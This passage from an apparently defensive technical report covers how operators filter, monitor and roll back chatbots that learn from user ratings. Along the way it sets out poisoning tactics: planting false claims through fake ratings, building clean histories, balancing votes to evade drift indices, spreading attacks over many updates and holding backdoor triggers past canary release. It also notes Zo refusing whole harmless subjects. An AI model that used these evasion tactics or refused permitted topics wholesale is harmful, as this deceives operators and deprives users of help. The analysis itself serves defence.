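Xu and colleagues trained reward models on different sets of labels and tested how well each one predicted the judgements of paid raters. To clean the users' ratings, they discarded all ratings from users who disagreed too often with a model trained on the other users' ratings.

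| Training labels | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings, raw | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, cleaned | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid labels and cleaned ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Cleaning the user ratings gained 1.3 percentage points, while paid labels gained 8.1 with about a quarter as many examples (22,928 versus 94,428 user ratings). Adding the cleaned ratings to the paid labels helped slightly overall but reduced accuracy on safety.

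The comparison favours the paid labels because paid raters also supplied the test's correct answers. It also left out messages on which the three raters disagreed, where a user's knowledge of the conversation might have mattered most.

The team then tested what to train the chatbot on. Some earlier chatbots had learned by imitating what people said to them. When the team trained a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 on users' own messages, the share of its answers that the reward model classed as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training on all of the chatbot's past answers raised the share to 84.2%, and training on only the answers that users had rated raised it to 85.1%. The biggest gain, to 90.4%, came from using the reward model to score every past answer and then training the chatbot towards the good ones and away from the bad.

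The last result is partly circular, because the same reward model chose the training examples and graded the outcome. But the chatbot's answers also moved closer to expert-written ones, and after further rounds of this training paid raters preferred the full-sized chatbot too. Imitating users moved the answers further from the experts'. Users' messages are a poor model for a chatbot even when they are polite, because people mostly ask for help and the chatbot is supposed to give it.

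### Cleaning feedback with language models

By 2026, operators could use a large language model to work out from a conversation what the user thought of an answer. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion about the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. After sorting and cleaning, the team had 186,000 examples.

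A reward model trained on these examples, with no paid comparisons, scored 70% on a difficult test of whether reward models can ignore superficial style. The best of eight conventional models scored 63%. On another standard test, it scored 86% and the best conventional model scored 95%. Real users' feedback therefore looks more useful than it did in 2023, although the two studies used different tests and much of the improvement may come from better models.

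While cleaning the data, the team corrected 572 complaints about proper refusals, just 0.3% of the data. Without this step, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

With the correction, the reward model too often prefers a refusal when a request is harmless, a drawback the paper hardly discusses. Its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, was 97% without the correction and 72% with it. Average accuracy across the two kinds of request still rose from 63% to 81%, so the correction was worth making.

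Language models are also unreliable judges of feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve an answer with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a strong model which version was better. It chose the right one in 34% of cases for the large model's answers and 54% for the small model's.

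The figures for real conversations are uncertain, because another model was used to judge whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments matched a human check only weakly. Tests with errors planted by the researchers gave a similar but less severe result. An automatic filter may therefore discard the most valuable feedback, which contains information the model couldn't derive on its own.

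### Filters that are too loose or too strict

SafetyMix tested a single round of training. In a real update loop, a mistake by the filter in one round can change the examples the system produces for the next. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with a small model that shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the user. A separate model with fixed weights chose which attempts to keep based on the simulated users' reactions.

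Training only on real successes raised the shopping model's score from 13 to about 62 out of 100. With the reaction-reading filter, two of five runs came close to that score. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, when the filter had let through one to three failures. In each case the user had thanked the assistant warmly for trying and then left, and the filter had classified this as praise. At least 96% of the training data in those three runs came from failed attempts.

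A stricter filter first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 16% for the earlier version, but it also recognised fewer real approvals. Four of five runs now scored 53 to 60 after two weeks. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although their lessons were still mostly correct. Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few lessons.

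Identifying users' reactions correctly doesn't help if the users are mistaken. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The filter identified their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it approved were failures.

The models in this study were tiny, and a larger one trained on more varied data would probably not collapse after three bad examples. Still, the results show why an operator can't just make a filter as strict as possible. The users in the study weren't hostile, but an attacker who thanked the assistant for every failure would look just like them.

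### Dialects that classifiers mistake for abuse

Many filters use a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how offensive a message is. These classifiers are more likely to flag ordinary speech from some groups than from others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in all five datasets they tested.

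The problem persists. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier. On average, it scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as text in standard American English, and its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high. This is a small study by one independent researcher, and a higher average score doesn't necessarily put a message over the limit for removal.

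Judging users by their whole record can amplify a classifier's bias. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages in standard English and 10% of those in a minority dialect, and the operator excludes everyone with at least three flags in 20 messages. If the errors are independent, the filter removes about 7.5% of harmless users who write in standard English and 32% of those who write in the dialect, a fourfold difference even though the error rates per message differ only twofold.

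Reward models have a related bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on African American Language than on mainstream English. The models often scored text in the dialect lower and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user wrote in the dialect. An operator that filters out these users and then scores the remaining data with such a reward model disadvantages them twice.

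Poisoning can also harm these users more than others. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) found that a small amount of poisoned data made models' replies to African American English much more toxic but changed their replies to standard English little. An operator that tested only in standard English would probably miss the attack.

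Labels from paid raters may still be unfair. In the 2019 study, annotators were much less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect. In a later study by Sap and colleagues, annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. An operator that relies on paid raters for trusted data should therefore tell them about dialects and check whether different groups of raters disagree.

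### New accounts and clean histories

A user-level filter has little to go on when an account is new. One solution is to assume that everyone is average until there is evidence otherwise. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company system that does this for votes on stored advice, using the formula

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

Here v is the number of votes, R is the share that are positive, C is the starting assumption of 0.5, and m sets how many votes it takes to move away from that assumption. On the system's ten-point trust scale, four votes, all positive, raise a typical entry only from 7.0 to 7.71.

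An operator could rate users in the same way. With m = 10, a newcomer whose first two ratings both agree with trusted data would score (2 + 5)/12 = 0.58. Someone with 90 ratings out of 100 that agree would score 0.86. The newcomer's feedback would count for less, but the operator wouldn't have to discard it.

The formula offers little protection against fake accounts. The company system allows each identity one vote in each of two channels, one for agents and one for people. Employees can't easily create new identities, but an attacker on a public website often can. Thirty positive votes in each channel would raise the same entry to 9.4.

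Attackers can also build a good record before planting false ratings. In the trust-score example, suppose an account's other ratings average 0.9 and the model gives a planted false rating a probability of only 0.2. The score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, which passes the cut-off of 0.5. SafetyMix provides little evidence about this tactic, since its ordinary trolls mislabelled 80% of their messages.

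Having to build a clean history makes the attack more work. If an account needs nine honest ratings for every false one, planting 250 false ratings takes 2,500 in total, or about 42 hours at one a minute, though an attacker could automate much of this. The honest ratings would still be useful to the operator, but they would probably be about easy questions, while the false ones would all be about the attacker's chosen subject. A filter that scores each user separately on each subject would therefore be harder to fool than one that gives each user a single score.

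Some companies and researchers exclude people with short histories. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, kept only users with enough conversations and meaningful feedback, and found that filtering for quality was essential. Requiring a history keeps out disposable accounts, but it also excludes newcomers, who may have different problems from regular users. It can also reduce variety, and Peng and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the same amount of data did better when the examples came from ten times as many people.

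### Honest people with unusual preferences

A filter that looks for disagreement will also catch sincere people whose tastes differ from the majority's. In a sample of 5,000 ChatGPT users, Jin and colleagues found that 84.5% preferred serious, professional answers and 4.9% preferred casual, funny ones. They also found that 60% wanted expert detail, while 24% wanted explanations a beginner could follow. If a checking model has learned the majority's taste, someone who keeps rewarding jokes will look like a troll.

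The operator can reduce this risk by treating disagreement as evidence of hostility only on questions with a right answer, such as whether a piece of code runs. On matters of taste, the system can learn a user's preference and apply it to that user alone. Jin and colleagues do something similar by giving the model a written summary of each person's preferences during training, so that it can learn to joke with someone who likes jokes without joking with everyone.

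Much ordinary feedback seems to be personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real criticism, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. In one example of the rest, a person asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That correction belongs in the person's memory store, where it helps them without changing the recipe for anyone else.

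## Testing updates before release and monitoring them afterwards

Some bad feedback gets past any filter, so an operator also has to check what the system has learned from it. Careful companies do this by releasing each update in stages. They test the new checkpoint on fixed questions and known attacks, compare it with the current version, and give it to a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. They keep monitoring it after that because some failures appear only in use and users' feedback can change.

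### Fixed questions and known attacks

A fixed test set is a form of trusted data, so the operator never adds users' material to it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact, frozen set that covers the product's main uses and its past failures. The operator reruns the set whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates or the documents the system searches. Testers compare the new answers with the old ones to find new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information and increased bias, but the wording can differ.

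Separate scores for each area of risk are more useful than one average. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are about doses of medicine, and an update makes the model get ten of those wrong. The overall score falls by only one percentage point, while the score for doses falls by half. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which is about companies that build on a model someone else hosts and updates, reports a small trial in which targeted tests revealed declines that overall scores did not show.

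A fixed test set misses problems that its questions don't cover. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery for this reason, and a general-knowledge exam missed the invented animals in the coin-flip experiments. Attackers can exploit this by choosing an obscure subject. If a planted falsehood affects one question in 100,000, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen questions has only about a 10% chance of including an affected one.

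Operators can also test for known attacks by asking the system about claims that people have tried to plant before, repeating old jailbreaks and trying commands such as Tay's "repeat after me". These tests catch copied attacks and old faults that have come back. They rarely catch a new backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. A two-word trigger from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possibilities.

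### Comparison with the current version

The next check is to give the old and new versions the same prompts and examine where their answers differ. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes how one team does this for software that detects attacks on language models. Before release, the team runs both versions on a curated set of prompts, and security specialists review the differences. The decision to release also depends on a shadow test, in which the new version handles live requests without affecting what users see. The whole process takes days to weeks.

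Comparing the new chatbot's answers with the current one's can reveal a problem even if nobody has written down the right answers. If the current chatbot has no information about the wag and the new one describes its habits, a reviewer will want to know why. But the prompts must include a question about the wag, and the comparison won't show a fault that both versions share.

Comparing each update only with the latest version also misses slow changes. Suppose an update may lower the share of dangerous requests the model refuses by at most half a percentage point. A system that updates every five hours, as Cursor's coding agent can, goes through about 34 versions a week. Each could pass the test while the refusal rate fell by 17 points in total. A patient attacker could exploit this by spreading poisoned ratings over many updates, and ordinary drift can have the same effect. The operator should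 also compare each candidate with an old checkpoint that it trusts.

### Release to a small group

In a canary release, a company first gives an update to a small share of users. For changes to a system's prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic and watching errors, response times and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. If the results get worse, the company goes back to the previous version. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) argues for a canary release after the fixed tests, because a version that does well on selected documents may do badly on the unusual ones that real users bring.

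*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds two conditions. The company must decide in advance what will stop the trial and who has the authority to stop it. It must also keep the new version frozen during the trial, since otherwise users would no longer get the version that passed the tests. If the system has to adapt during the trial, the company should treat each resulting version as a new candidate, unless it has separately justified a procedure for continuous learning.

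A long trial is hard to combine with very frequent updates. A company that updates every five hours would produce nine more versions during a 48-hour trial. It could shorten the trial, which works for faults that show up within an hour, such as code that doesn't run, or it could update less often.

A canary release is good at finding crashes, slow answers and common complaints, but poor at finding a rare falsehood. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million messages a day and sends 5% of them to the new version for two days, a total of one million messages. A falsehood that affects one in 100,000 messages would reach about ten people. If users rate 0.1% of messages, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the ten would rate the answer, and that person might well believe it.

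Attackers can also interfere with the trial. If the company assigns users to versions at random, fake accounts end up in both groups and their votes largely cancel out. But an attacker who has planted a claim can ask each account's chatbot about it to find out which ones have the new version, then approve only those answers. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) raises a related problem for updates that respond to a change in the data. The data may still be changing during the trial, and the change may already have corrupted the new version. If a campaign of false ratings is still running, a version that has learned from it could look better than the old one because it agrees with the campaign.

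When the company extends the release to more users, it gets another chance to find rare faults and problems that affect only some groups. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can avoid detection at this stage by not using the trigger, which will still work after the release has reached everyone.

### Measuring a change in the votes

Monitoring after release usually starts with a comparison between recent data and an earlier period. Banks have a standard measure for this, the population stability index (PSI). They use it to check whether the people now applying for loans resemble those on whom they built their credit model, since it can take a year to find out who fails to repay. For each category, q is the earlier share and p the current one, and

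PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

The index is 0 if nothing has changed. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a serious change, though *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, sets the upper level at 0.2.

Suppose a chatbot normally gets 10,000 votes a week, half of them upvotes, and an attacker adds 100 upvotes. The share of upvotes rises from 50% to 50.495%, and the share of downvotes falls to 49.505%. The index is

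0.00495 × ln(0.50495/0.5) − 0.00495 × ln(0.49505/0.5) ≈ 0.0001

This is about 1/2,500 of the 0.25 needed to set off an alarm. The attacker would have to add about 9,200 upvotes, almost as many as all the real votes, to reach that level. Yet Hilel and colleagues planted false news in a small model with one hostile rating for every hundred ordinary ones, at least according to their multiple-choice test.

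The same 100 votes are easy to see in a smaller group. Suppose they all come from new accounts and concern one topic. New accounts otherwise cast about 25 votes a week, and the topic otherwise gets 40 a week.

| Votes the operator looks at | Upvotes before | Upvotes after | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 50% | 50.5% | 0.0001 |
| Votes on the topic | 50% | 86% | 0.64 |
| Votes from new accounts | 50% | 90% | 0.88 |

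Lowering the alarm threshold for the overall share of upvotes would not help, because with about 10,000 votes, chance alone typically moves that share by half a percentage point, as much as the attack does. An operator therefore has to monitor topics and groups of users as well as totals. An attacker can avoid the check on new accounts by using old ones, but someone who wants to plant a particular claim can't easily avoid its topic.

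du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out several weaknesses of such measures. The alarm levels are hard to justify statistically, and ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem, because in a very large sample they flag changes too small to matter. An average can also stay the same while two changes underneath it cancel out. And an alarm doesn't reveal the cause. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every applicant suddenly has one more credit enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

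An attacker using the coin-flip attack would exploit the problem of cancelling changes without extra effort, because the attack's upvotes and downvotes roughly balance. If the attacker casts 200 such votes on the topic with 40 real votes, the share of upvotes stays at about 50% and the index stays near 0, but the number of votes rises from 40 to 240. An operator that watches only the balance of votes would miss this attack, so it should also watch how many votes each topic gets.

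### Detectors for continuous data

The index requires someone to choose which two periods to compare. This choice matters, because a long period can hide a sudden change and a short one can hide a gradual one, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains. ADWIN, a widely used detector that Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, adjusts the period automatically. For a stream of votes, it works as follows:

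1. Keep a window of recent votes, and add each new vote to it.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points.
3. If the average of the two parts differs by more than chance would explain at any of these points, report a change and drop the older votes.
4. Otherwise, let the window grow.

While votes are stable, the window grows and the detector becomes sensitive to smaller changes. After a sudden change, it quickly drops the old data. The method has mathematical limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. Its main drawback is delay. The number of votes it needs grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, so detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many votes.

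Many common drift detectors that compare two time windows miss some changes, and which ones they miss depends on the windows. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove that a detector comparing each week with the one before cannot detect a pattern that repeats exactly every week. This can be useful, as when they looked for a leak in a water network: detectors with one-day windows flagged weekends, while those with one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. But one-week windows would also hide a campaign that sent the same hostile votes every Monday, once it was under way. Running several detectors with different windows helps, because an attacker then has to find a pattern that all of them miss.

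A system that learns quickly can also hide a change from its own monitor. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, studied a common type of monitor that adds up a model's errors. After each prediction it updates a total,

S_new = max(0, S + e − p₀ − δ)

where e is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, p₀ is the normal error rate and δ is a small allowance. It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 25 and δ = 0.01, a rise of 33 percentage points in the error rate adds 0.32 per prediction on average, so the alarm takes about 78 predictions. If the model adapts after 40, the total peaks at about 13 and then shrinks.

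The simulations used a set of decision trees that kept learning. With the threshold at 25, the monitor missed every change that raised the error rate by less than 11 points, because the signal was too weak. It missed only 8% of changes of around 33 points but 96% of 50-point changes, because the model adapted fastest to the largest changes. Lowering the threshold to 8 fixed this but caused many false alarms on noisy data. ADWIN, which doesn't add up errors in this way, missed fewer than 5% of large changes when it checked after every prediction. In a popular software library it checks only every 32 predictions by default, and at that setting it missed more than half of the largest changes.

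To detect a hostile campaign against a chatbot, an operator should track how well a frozen copy of an earlier model predicts users' ratings, rather than rely on the latest model's predictions. The latest model's predictions will be wrong when the campaign starts, but once the model has learned from the campaign, they will be right again and the monitor will no longer detect it. The frozen copy would still mispredict the hostile ratings.

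### Real change or attack

Drift detectors look for change but don't identify who caused it. Łukasz Korycki and Bartosz Krawczyk studied this problem in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020). An attacker can imitate a change so that the system adapts to false data, or wait for a real change and send contradictory examples so that the system fails to adapt. If the operator pays people to label unusual examples, hostile examples also use up the budget, even when the labellers recognise them.

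Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks that corrupt scattered examples from attacks that add a coherent group of false examples resembling a genuine new pattern. They injected both into 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, each with 1 million to 9.6 million examples. For the scattered attack, they randomly changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples. For the coherent attack, they added 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. They measured the accuracy of a classifier that relied on a drift detector to decide when to adapt.

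With five standard detectors, which did not include ADWIN, the classifier coped with small scattered attacks but often came close to random guessing as the attacks grew. The coherent attacks did more damage and eventually pushed it below random guessing, even though they added far fewer examples than the largest scattered attacks. They added at most 25,000, or 2.5% of the shortest streams.

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector resisted the attacks much better. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and reports a change when its reconstructions get worse. One safeguard, which limits how much extreme examples affect its training, helped most against scattered attacks. Another, which uses a model of noise to switch off inputs that look corrupted, helped most against coherent ones. The detector still outperformed the others with labels for only 5% to 30% of the examples.

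The researchers' summary score for robustness is confusing. The printed formula gives the share of accuracy lost, so a high score should be bad, yet they treat high scores as good. This is probably a mistake in the formula, since the accuracy results they describe also favour their detector. A more serious limitation is that nobody was trying to defeat the detector. The researchers generated the attacks automatically, and they assume that hostile data will usually be a small part of the stream and may come and go, while a real change becomes steadily more common. An attacker who started with a few false ratings and slowly added more would look like a real change.

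Newer work also suggests that an alarm is not proof of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a standard detector while poisoning a system that protects networks of connected devices. Some alarms coincided with the poisoning, but they were a small share of the total.

An operator can better judge whether a change in user feedback is genuine by looking for the same change somewhere the attacker can't reach. If people suddenly approve of answers that recommend a new phone, the operator can check whether the phone exists and whether long-standing customers also approve. This works well for facts and public events but less well for tastes, where there may be no trusted source and the first people to change their minds can look like a coordinated group.

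### Signals in users' feedback

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, set out what an operator should record to detect manipulation of live feedback. Their example is a travel assistant that learns which airlines people like. An attacker's bots give five stars whenever it picks an expensive fraudulent company and one star when it picks an honest one. The paper proposes three main signals:

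- **Volume and source.** The operator records how fast ratings arrive and how much authority each sender has, and gives unusual ratings an anomaly score.
- **Shifts within groups.** For example, five-star ratings for one tool might rise by 400% in a single region or range of internet addresses.
- **Timing.** Ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals often come from a script.

An attacker who knows about these signals can weaken all of them by adding random delays, renting internet addresses in many places and sending fewer ratings from each account, though this makes the attack slower and more expensive. Innocent events can also trigger these signals. A news story may send thousands of people to the same topic within an hour, and a school class may rate answers from a single address.

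Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking whether less safe answers are getting better ratings than safer ones, and whether users' satisfaction is rising while the system breaks more of its own rules. These checks are harder to evade, because an attacker who wants a chatbot to learn to comply with dangerous requests has to reward it for complying. They could also detect drift without an attacker, since sincere users sometimes reward risky answers too. They would not detect an invented animal or a false share price, because neither would lower a safety score.

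These signals come from a position paper with no experiments, so it gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or recommended thresholds. The signals are sensible, and several resemble the ones that protected the web firewall in the WAPP study, such as requiring similar requests from many addresses over many hours. But there is no evidence yet of how well they work on chatbot ratings.

### Privacy and human review

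To use these signals, a company has to keep records of who rated what, when and from where, but those records can put users' privacy at risk. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logs store the customer's card number and security code in plain text, where staff can read them. The researchers recommend masking sensitive details before storing anything, measuring how often the masking works and recording who looks at the logs.

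Much of the monitoring doesn't require the text of conversations. A count of upvotes by topic, account age and hour is enough for the index and most of the timing checks, and the company can delete the detailed records after a short period. Counts for small groups reveal attacks best, but a weekly count for a rare disease in one town may identify a patient. Checking whether alarms fall unfairly on speakers of a minority dialect raises a similar privacy problem, because the company must first guess who speaks it.

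Monitoring many small groups also produces many false alarms. Suppose a topic gets 20 honest votes a week and people are equally likely to vote up or down. The index will exceed 0.25 whenever at least 15 votes go the same way, which happens by chance about 4% of the time. A company that watches 1,000 such topics would get about 41 false alarms a week, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about ten hours. Waiting for 100 votes per topic would remove almost all of them, but the obscure topics that attackers prefer might take months to collect that many.

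Zhang and colleagues propose ranking alarms by how much harm they could indicate, and running fast automatic checks first so that only doubtful cases need slower analysis by a language model. A person then has to reconstruct what happened and decide whether it was an attack, a fault or a real change in what people want. Attackers can make this harder by setting off alarms on purpose, much as hostile examples use up a labelling budget.

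During the review, the operator can stop using new ratings on the affected topic while the system continues to answer questions about it. If the alarm is false, the operator loses only a few days of feedback on that topic.

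## Correcting, rolling back and removing what was learned

An operator that finds its system has learned something bad can train it further to change the behaviour, restore an earlier version, or remove the influence of the examples that caused the problem. These repairs matter most when the lesson is in the model's weights, because the operator can simply delete a lesson held in a prompt or stored memory.

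| Repair | Speed | Completeness | Useful learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Hours to days | Changes the behaviour it targets, but later training can bring it back | Little or a great deal, depending on the examples |
| Rollback | Often within a day | Complete for the weights, if the saved version is clean | Everything since that version |
| Removal by retraining | Up to the full training time | Complete, if the operator knows all the bad examples | Only the removed examples |
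| Removal by approximate unlearning | A fraction of the training time | Unreliable | Varies widely |

### Teaching a chatbot safer replies

Xu and colleagues tested further training on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. It had already learned from past ratings, and a reward model classed 90.4% of its answers as good. But in the most hostile conversations, only 59.8% of its answers were safe, slightly fewer than before it learned from the ratings.

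The team used a safety classifier to find unsafe answers from live use, then tried several ways of training on them. One method penalised the unsafe answers. Another replaced each with the same stock reply, which called the subject sensitive and suggested changing the topic. A third used varied replies that named the topic the user had just raised. The last added counterexamples, which penalised the chatbot for giving these cautious replies in harmless conversations.

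| Training added | Answers classed as good | Safe answers, ordinary conversations | Safe answers, most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Penalties for unsafe answers | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| One stock reply | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied replies | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied replies with counterexamples | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

Penalties alone often made the chatbot incoherent, probably because they taught it what to avoid but not what to say instead. The stock reply appeared so often in training that the chatbot also used it when nothing was wrong. An operator that tested only hostile conversations would have missed this problem and judged the repair nearly perfect.

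Microsoft's Zo, the chatbot that followed Tay, avoided whole subjects, such as politics and religion. This made offensive posts less likely, but it also meant Zo wouldn't discuss those subjects with people who had harmless reasons to mention them.

The BlenderBot figures come from automatic graders, and the safety classifier that chose the training examples also graded the results. The classifier would therefore have missed the same kinds of unsafe answers in both training and testing. The large differences between the methods are still informative, because the same graders scored every method.

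An operator can also retrain the filter that checks a chatbot's answers before users see them. After Xu and colleagues did this with examples from live use, the filter's score on such examples rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old score was low partly because the old filter had been running during that use, so the unsafe answers in the data were ones it had missed. On an older set of deliberately tricky messages, the score fell from 86 to 79 after retraining.

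### When later training undoes the repair

A system that keeps learning can lose a repair the same way it learned the fault. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model, on medicine, then law, then computer code, using 5,000 ordinary examples for each. They measured safety by averaging the model's scores for refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding social bias.

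| Stage or method | Safety | Skill in the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary training | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Training with 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

One model lost more than half of its safety score after fine-tuning, even though nobody was attacking it. A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this loss as a structural property of fine-tuning, since even harmless data can cause it. Guo and colleagues cite one possible reason from earlier research, which found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so that it opens with a refusal. This change is easy to reverse because it is so shallow.

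SafeAnchor estimates which directions of change in the LoRA add-on matter most for safety and removes most of the movement in those directions from each training step. After each subject, it also tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its starting level, SafeAnchor briefly trains the model on safety examples again. This happened three times in 15 rounds of training.

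The method kept 93.2% of the original safety score after three rounds, an average of about 97.7% per round. If a system lost safety at that rate with every update, it would have about 45% of its original score left after 34 updates, which is a week of updating every five hours. This is not a forecast, because most live updates are much smaller than a round of medical training. But a protection that works well over three updates may not be enough for a system that updates constantly.

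Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several methods of preserving safety, on harmless training data and on data with harmful examples mixed in. The best was Dark Experience Replay, which stores harmful prompts along with the safe model's raw scores for each possible next token. During later training it minimises

loss = loss on the new data + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

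where the squared term is an average over the stored prompts and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. The stored scores contain more information than a written refusal, because they also record which other answers the safe model considered likely.

Replaying stored examples mainly protects the behaviour those examples cover, which is why standard safety examples did little against the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment. After correcting a specific fault, an operator should therefore add examples of the correction to the set it replays in every later update.

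### What a rollback has to restore

Restoring old weights is quick and doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o this way in about a day. But the weights are only one part of a system that learns, and the other parts may have learned the same fault.

| What to save with each version | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, with the settings needed to resume training | The operator has nothing to restore, or can't continue training from it |
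| Stored memories | The restored model reads the same false memories again |
| Training logs, showing which examples and accounts fed each update | The operator can't tell when the bad examples entered |
| Filters | A filter that learned from the attackers lets their next examples through |
| Reward models | A poisoned reward model teaches the restored chatbot the same lesson |
| Prompts | Old weights run with instructions that nobody has tested on them |

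*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends several of these records for agents, including versioned logs and rules for how long to keep memories. It also recommends building rollback into the safeguards that run before and after an agent acts. Restoring an agent's model can't reverse a payment the agent has made or an email it has sent, so some of the repair has to happen outside the model.

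The operator shouldn't always restore every part to the same date. If a user told an assistant about a nut allergy on Tuesday, restoring Monday's memory store would delete a true and important fact. Deleting memories individually, using records of where each came from, is safer. The operator may also want to keep a recent filter that blocks a newly discovered attack, even if it rolls back everything else.

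Rollback can also conflict with privacy. Suppose a user asks for their data to be deleted on Wednesday, and the operator removes its influence from the model. If the operator then rolls back to Monday's version, that influence returns. The operator therefore needs a list of the deletion requests made since that version was saved, to apply again after the rollback.

### Fourteen checkpoints in three days

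Suppose a company releases a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can. At noon on Monday, an update trains the model on false ratings submitted in a campaign, and the company notices at noon on Thursday. In those 72 hours it has released about 14 checkpoints (72 / 5 = 14.4), and all of them may be affected because each started from the weights of the one before. If the company fixes only the latest, there are still 13 others that it must not restore by mistake.

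To find the first bad version, the company can test one from the middle of the period, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about four tests instead of 14. It works only if the company has a test that reveals the fault and the fault persists once it appears. Gradual drift has no clear starting point, so the company has to decide how much drift is acceptable.

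Restoring Monday morning's version removes the bad lesson from the weights, along with three days of useful learning and any safety fixes from that period. The company might want to recover the useful part by training again on the three days of logs, but those logs are suspect for several reasons:

- They still contain the false ratings, and more may have arrived each day.
- The affected checkpoints wrote the answers that honest users rated, so even honest approval may reward the fault.
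- Any filter or reward model that the company updated during the period may have chosen or scored the examples wrongly.

The questions users asked are often still useful, because the company can put them to the restored model and collect ratings of its new answers. Most of the old ratings would have lost much of their value anyway under a training method like Cursor's, which works best with reactions to the current model.

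How many versions a company should keep depends on how long a fault might go unnoticed. Saving a checkpoint every five hours produces about 1,750 a year. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, so keeping a year's checkpoints would require about 350 terabytes. A company could instead keep every version for two weeks, then one a day for three months and one a month after that. A rollback would then lose at most an extra day of learning within the three months, and up to an extra month beyond them. If the company updates only a LoRA add-on, the files are so small that it can probably keep them all.

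### Retraining only the affected parts

Exact removal produces a model that could have resulted from training without the bad examples in the first place. The simplest way to achieve this is to delete the examples and train the whole model again. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

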